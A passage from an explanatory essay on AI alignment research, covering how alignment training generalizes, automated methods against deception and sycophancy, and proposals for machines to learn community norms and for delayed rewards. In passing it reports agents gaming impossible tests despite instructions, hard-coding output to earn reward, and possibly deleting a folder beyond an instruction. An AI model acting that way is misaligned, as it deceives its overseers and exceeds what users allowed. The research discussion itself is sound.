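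Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is partly consistent with the earlier study, which also found that narrow training had narrow effects. They differ mostly on how often the better methods succeed, and Lindsey's assessment is more recent.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up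 to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the team did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. All ten problems were also well known and had benchmarks, whereas a missing term is often one nobody has thought to measure.

### Learning from human institutions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed in 2018 that a machine should count a community's likely disapproval against an action. They based the idea on the way people internalize social penalties. A person can feel shame at a judgment she only imagines, and even children of two or three understand that a rule may apply in one setting and not in another.

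They distinguished this from learning an individual's preferences. A user may want her competitor's customer list, but an agent that learns only what she wants has no reason to refuse to steal it. The agent also has to learn what the people around her would accept, which emerges from how they behave as a group and can't be learned by asking one person.

Researchers have tried parts of this proposal. The masking experiment showed that language models can predict many missing contract terms, and Stanczak and colleagues list collections of social norms that developers can use in training. Getting agents to give those predictions enough weight is harder. The agents that gamed impossible tests often had explicit instructions not to, so not knowing the rule can't explain all of their behavior.

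Stanczak and colleagues also list Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. This only partly tests the 2018 proposal for a machine that could read the norms of whatever community it worked in, because Anthropic chooses the principles. The 2025 paper, which Hadfield co-wrote, still describes turning such ideas into robust methods as a new research direction, and it omits technical details by design.

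Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also made a suggestion that a developer could test more easily. Economists sometimes recommend selling a firm to the person whose decisions affect it most, so that she bears the full consequences. By analogy, a system that tags photographs could be rewarded for the social network's wider success, including the absence of bad publicity, as well as for correct tags. For an export agent, part of the reward could depend on whether the accountants used the file without asking for corrections. That reward would come late and wouldn't reflect errors the accountants overlooked, but it would be harder to earn with hard-coded output.

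They left open whether AI systems will need specialized legal institutions to resolve ambiguities. Very few such institutions exist. Stanczak and colleagues' examples of outside oversight are mostly documentation and guidelines, such as model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits. A shop owner can read in a model card that an agent makes mistakes, but she can't use it to settle whether her instruction allowed the agent to delete a folder.
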